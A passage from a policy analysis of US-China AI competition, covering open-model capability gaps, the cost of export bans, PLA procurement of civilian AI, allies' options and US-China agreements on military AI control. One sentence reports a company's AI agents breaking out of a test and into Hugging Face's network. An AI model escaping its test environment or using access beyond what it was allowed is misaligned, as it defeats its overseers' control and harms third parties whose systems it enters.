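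All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, which is what a government imposing a ban needs to know. The two lags can differ greatly after a sudden advance. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's short tasks because it matched models from February. It had not matched Mythos Preview, which arrived in April, and AISI does not claim that open models will catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

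### What a short gap means for denying access

In the earlier example, denial was worth about $580 million a month and the controls cost $3 billion. A four-month delay would be worth $2.3 billion, less than the controls cost, and a seven-month delay $4.1 billion. The measured gaps fall on both sides of the break-even point, so a government could not justify a ban just by pointing out that its companies were ahead.

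Even these values are probably too high, because they assume that the rival has no such asset during the delay, when it would have a model about as good as the leaders' models from a few months earlier. Denying the rival the newest model prevents only the extra work that model could do, which may be a great deal after a jump like Mythos Preview's but very little after a routine update.

A gap of a few months is more useful for preventing misuse. In the example of 200 software flaws, the agency that repaired five a day needed 40 days, well within even a four-month gap. The utility that repaired one a day needed 200 days, or nearly seven months. Slow defenders will still be exposed when an open model catches up, and after that no company can cut off the attackers. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 has already created working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that developers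 had published but users had not yet received.

Two countries whose models get similar test scores can still differ greatly in how much work they can do with them. With the same model, a country with 10,000 chips can run only a tenth as many agents as one with 100,000, and no test of a single agent would show the difference.

Cheaper models can reduce that difference. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. If those prices reflected the computing used, the country with 10,000 chips could do about a quarter as much work as the other, instead of a tenth. But prices also depend on profit margins and how badly a company wants customers, so this is only a rough estimate.

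Running more copies of a model can also make up for lower skill when a failed attempt has little consequence. At K3's success rate of one in ten on The Last Ones, an attacker would need 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with three at a success rate of seven in ten. A government with thousands of agents could make the extra attempts, unless the first few alerted the defenders.

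A chip shortage therefore limits China most in work that needs huge numbers of AI agents, such as searching all of a country's software for flaws or testing thousands of weapon designs in simulation. This supports controlling chips to slow a rival's engineering and suggests that keeping a model secret is worthwhile mainly when it is a large advance.

### How the Chinese military gets civilian AI

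The best public evidence comes from contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. One aim of military-civil fusion is to let more civilian firms compete for military work.

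State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still lead, making up 11 of the 15 top suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Civilian universities also compete. According to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025), Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 defence contracts for AI systems in the two years, including one for software to coordinate weapons at sea as a battle changes.

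The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million and averaged about $256,000, roughly what one engineer costs for a year in the earlier examples. By comparison, the Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies in July 2025 were worth up to $800 million combined. But the Chinese total leaves out classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues don't claim that the public ones are representative. Some companies also don't report their ties to the state.

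The contracts range from language models to autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, so they are weak evidence of how much engineering the PLA does with AI. The PLA can also download an open-weight model and run it on a closed network without a contract. The developer of such a model cannot withdraw it or limit its use, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. The PLA therefore has less reason than the Pentagon to worry about losing a supplier, though it probably has fewer chips for running agents.

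This variety of suppliers makes sanctions harder to target. The United States had not sanctioned the great majority of the private companies and research institutions in the study. It could sanction them, but new firms can replace them, and broad sanctions would also stop harmless research. Researchers in a later CSET study of the PLA's procurement requests argue that the United States keeps an advantage in computing power and operational experience. They add that slow procurement and conflicts with companies such as Anthropic are weakening its position, according to The Decoder.

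### What allies can do

The export ban of June 2026 applied equally to British hospitals and Chinese laboratories. Britain's government was better placed than most because AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5 before its launch. It could offer testing expertise in return, since few governments have a team that can find weaknesses in a frontier model.

Foreign companies that wanted Mythos for defensive work needed an invitation to Project Glasswing and, after the ban, the consent of American officials. Selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, so an ally's bank or power company could wait longer than an American one for the tool to find the same software flaws. Making allies wait is a poor way to prevent misuse, because attackers can reach American networks through foreign suppliers.

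The ban angered Europeans, according to CEPA, but allied governments had begun paying for their own computing long before. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to run the 500,000 agents of the illustrative data centre. Japan had promised over 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by 2030. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, enough for about 27,000 agents. This computing gives allies some protection if they lose access to a model, but most of the chips come from Nvidia, so a ban could still stop them from getting more.

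An ally can protect itself against a short cut-off much more cheaply. Running 1,000 agents on an open-weight model would take about 200 H100-class chips, which would rent for $3.4 million a year at the earlier spot price. If the chips were in its own country, no foreign company could switch the model off. The agents would be several months behind the best, but that is a small loss compared with stopping work.

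The best open models are Chinese. Running one domestically sends no data to China, but the user has to check it for hidden faults, and the United States may object to Chinese models in systems it shares with allies. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Chinese models still have a price advantage. DeepSeek charges $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, about a fifth of what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5.

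Some allies can bargain with chip supplies as well as money. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan. But withholding either would hurt the ally's own industry and might lead the US to withdraw military protection, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe in a dispute over software. Allies could more realistically seek a written promise of notice before they lose access to a model. Even 30 days' notice would let an ally move its most important work to another model.

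### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in talks before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. During the visit, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

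An incident channel could make it less likely that a government blames the wrong country for a failure or an attack, a danger that writers on deterrence worry about. If a company's agents broke out of a test and into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, American officials could explain what had happened before China retaliated. China would have to believe them, though, and the United States could use the same explanation to excuse a deliberate attack.

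On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua's account was vaguer, quoting Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

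The new agreement extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is harder to apply. Launching a nuclear missile is a distinct act, while "major" could mean many things, and a human who approves a hundred targets in a minute is only formally involved. Neither side can easily check how much the other's commanders leave to software. Seven weeks before the meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

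The United States has not eased its efforts to stay ahead of China. The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States "must stay ahead". He sees no conflict between competing with China and cooperating on safety, since both countries would suffer if AI started a war by mistake. Exchanging testing methods may make the two harder to separate. Showing China how to check whether a model can attack a power grid would help it keep such a model from criminals, but would also help the PLA identify which of its own models was best at such attacks.
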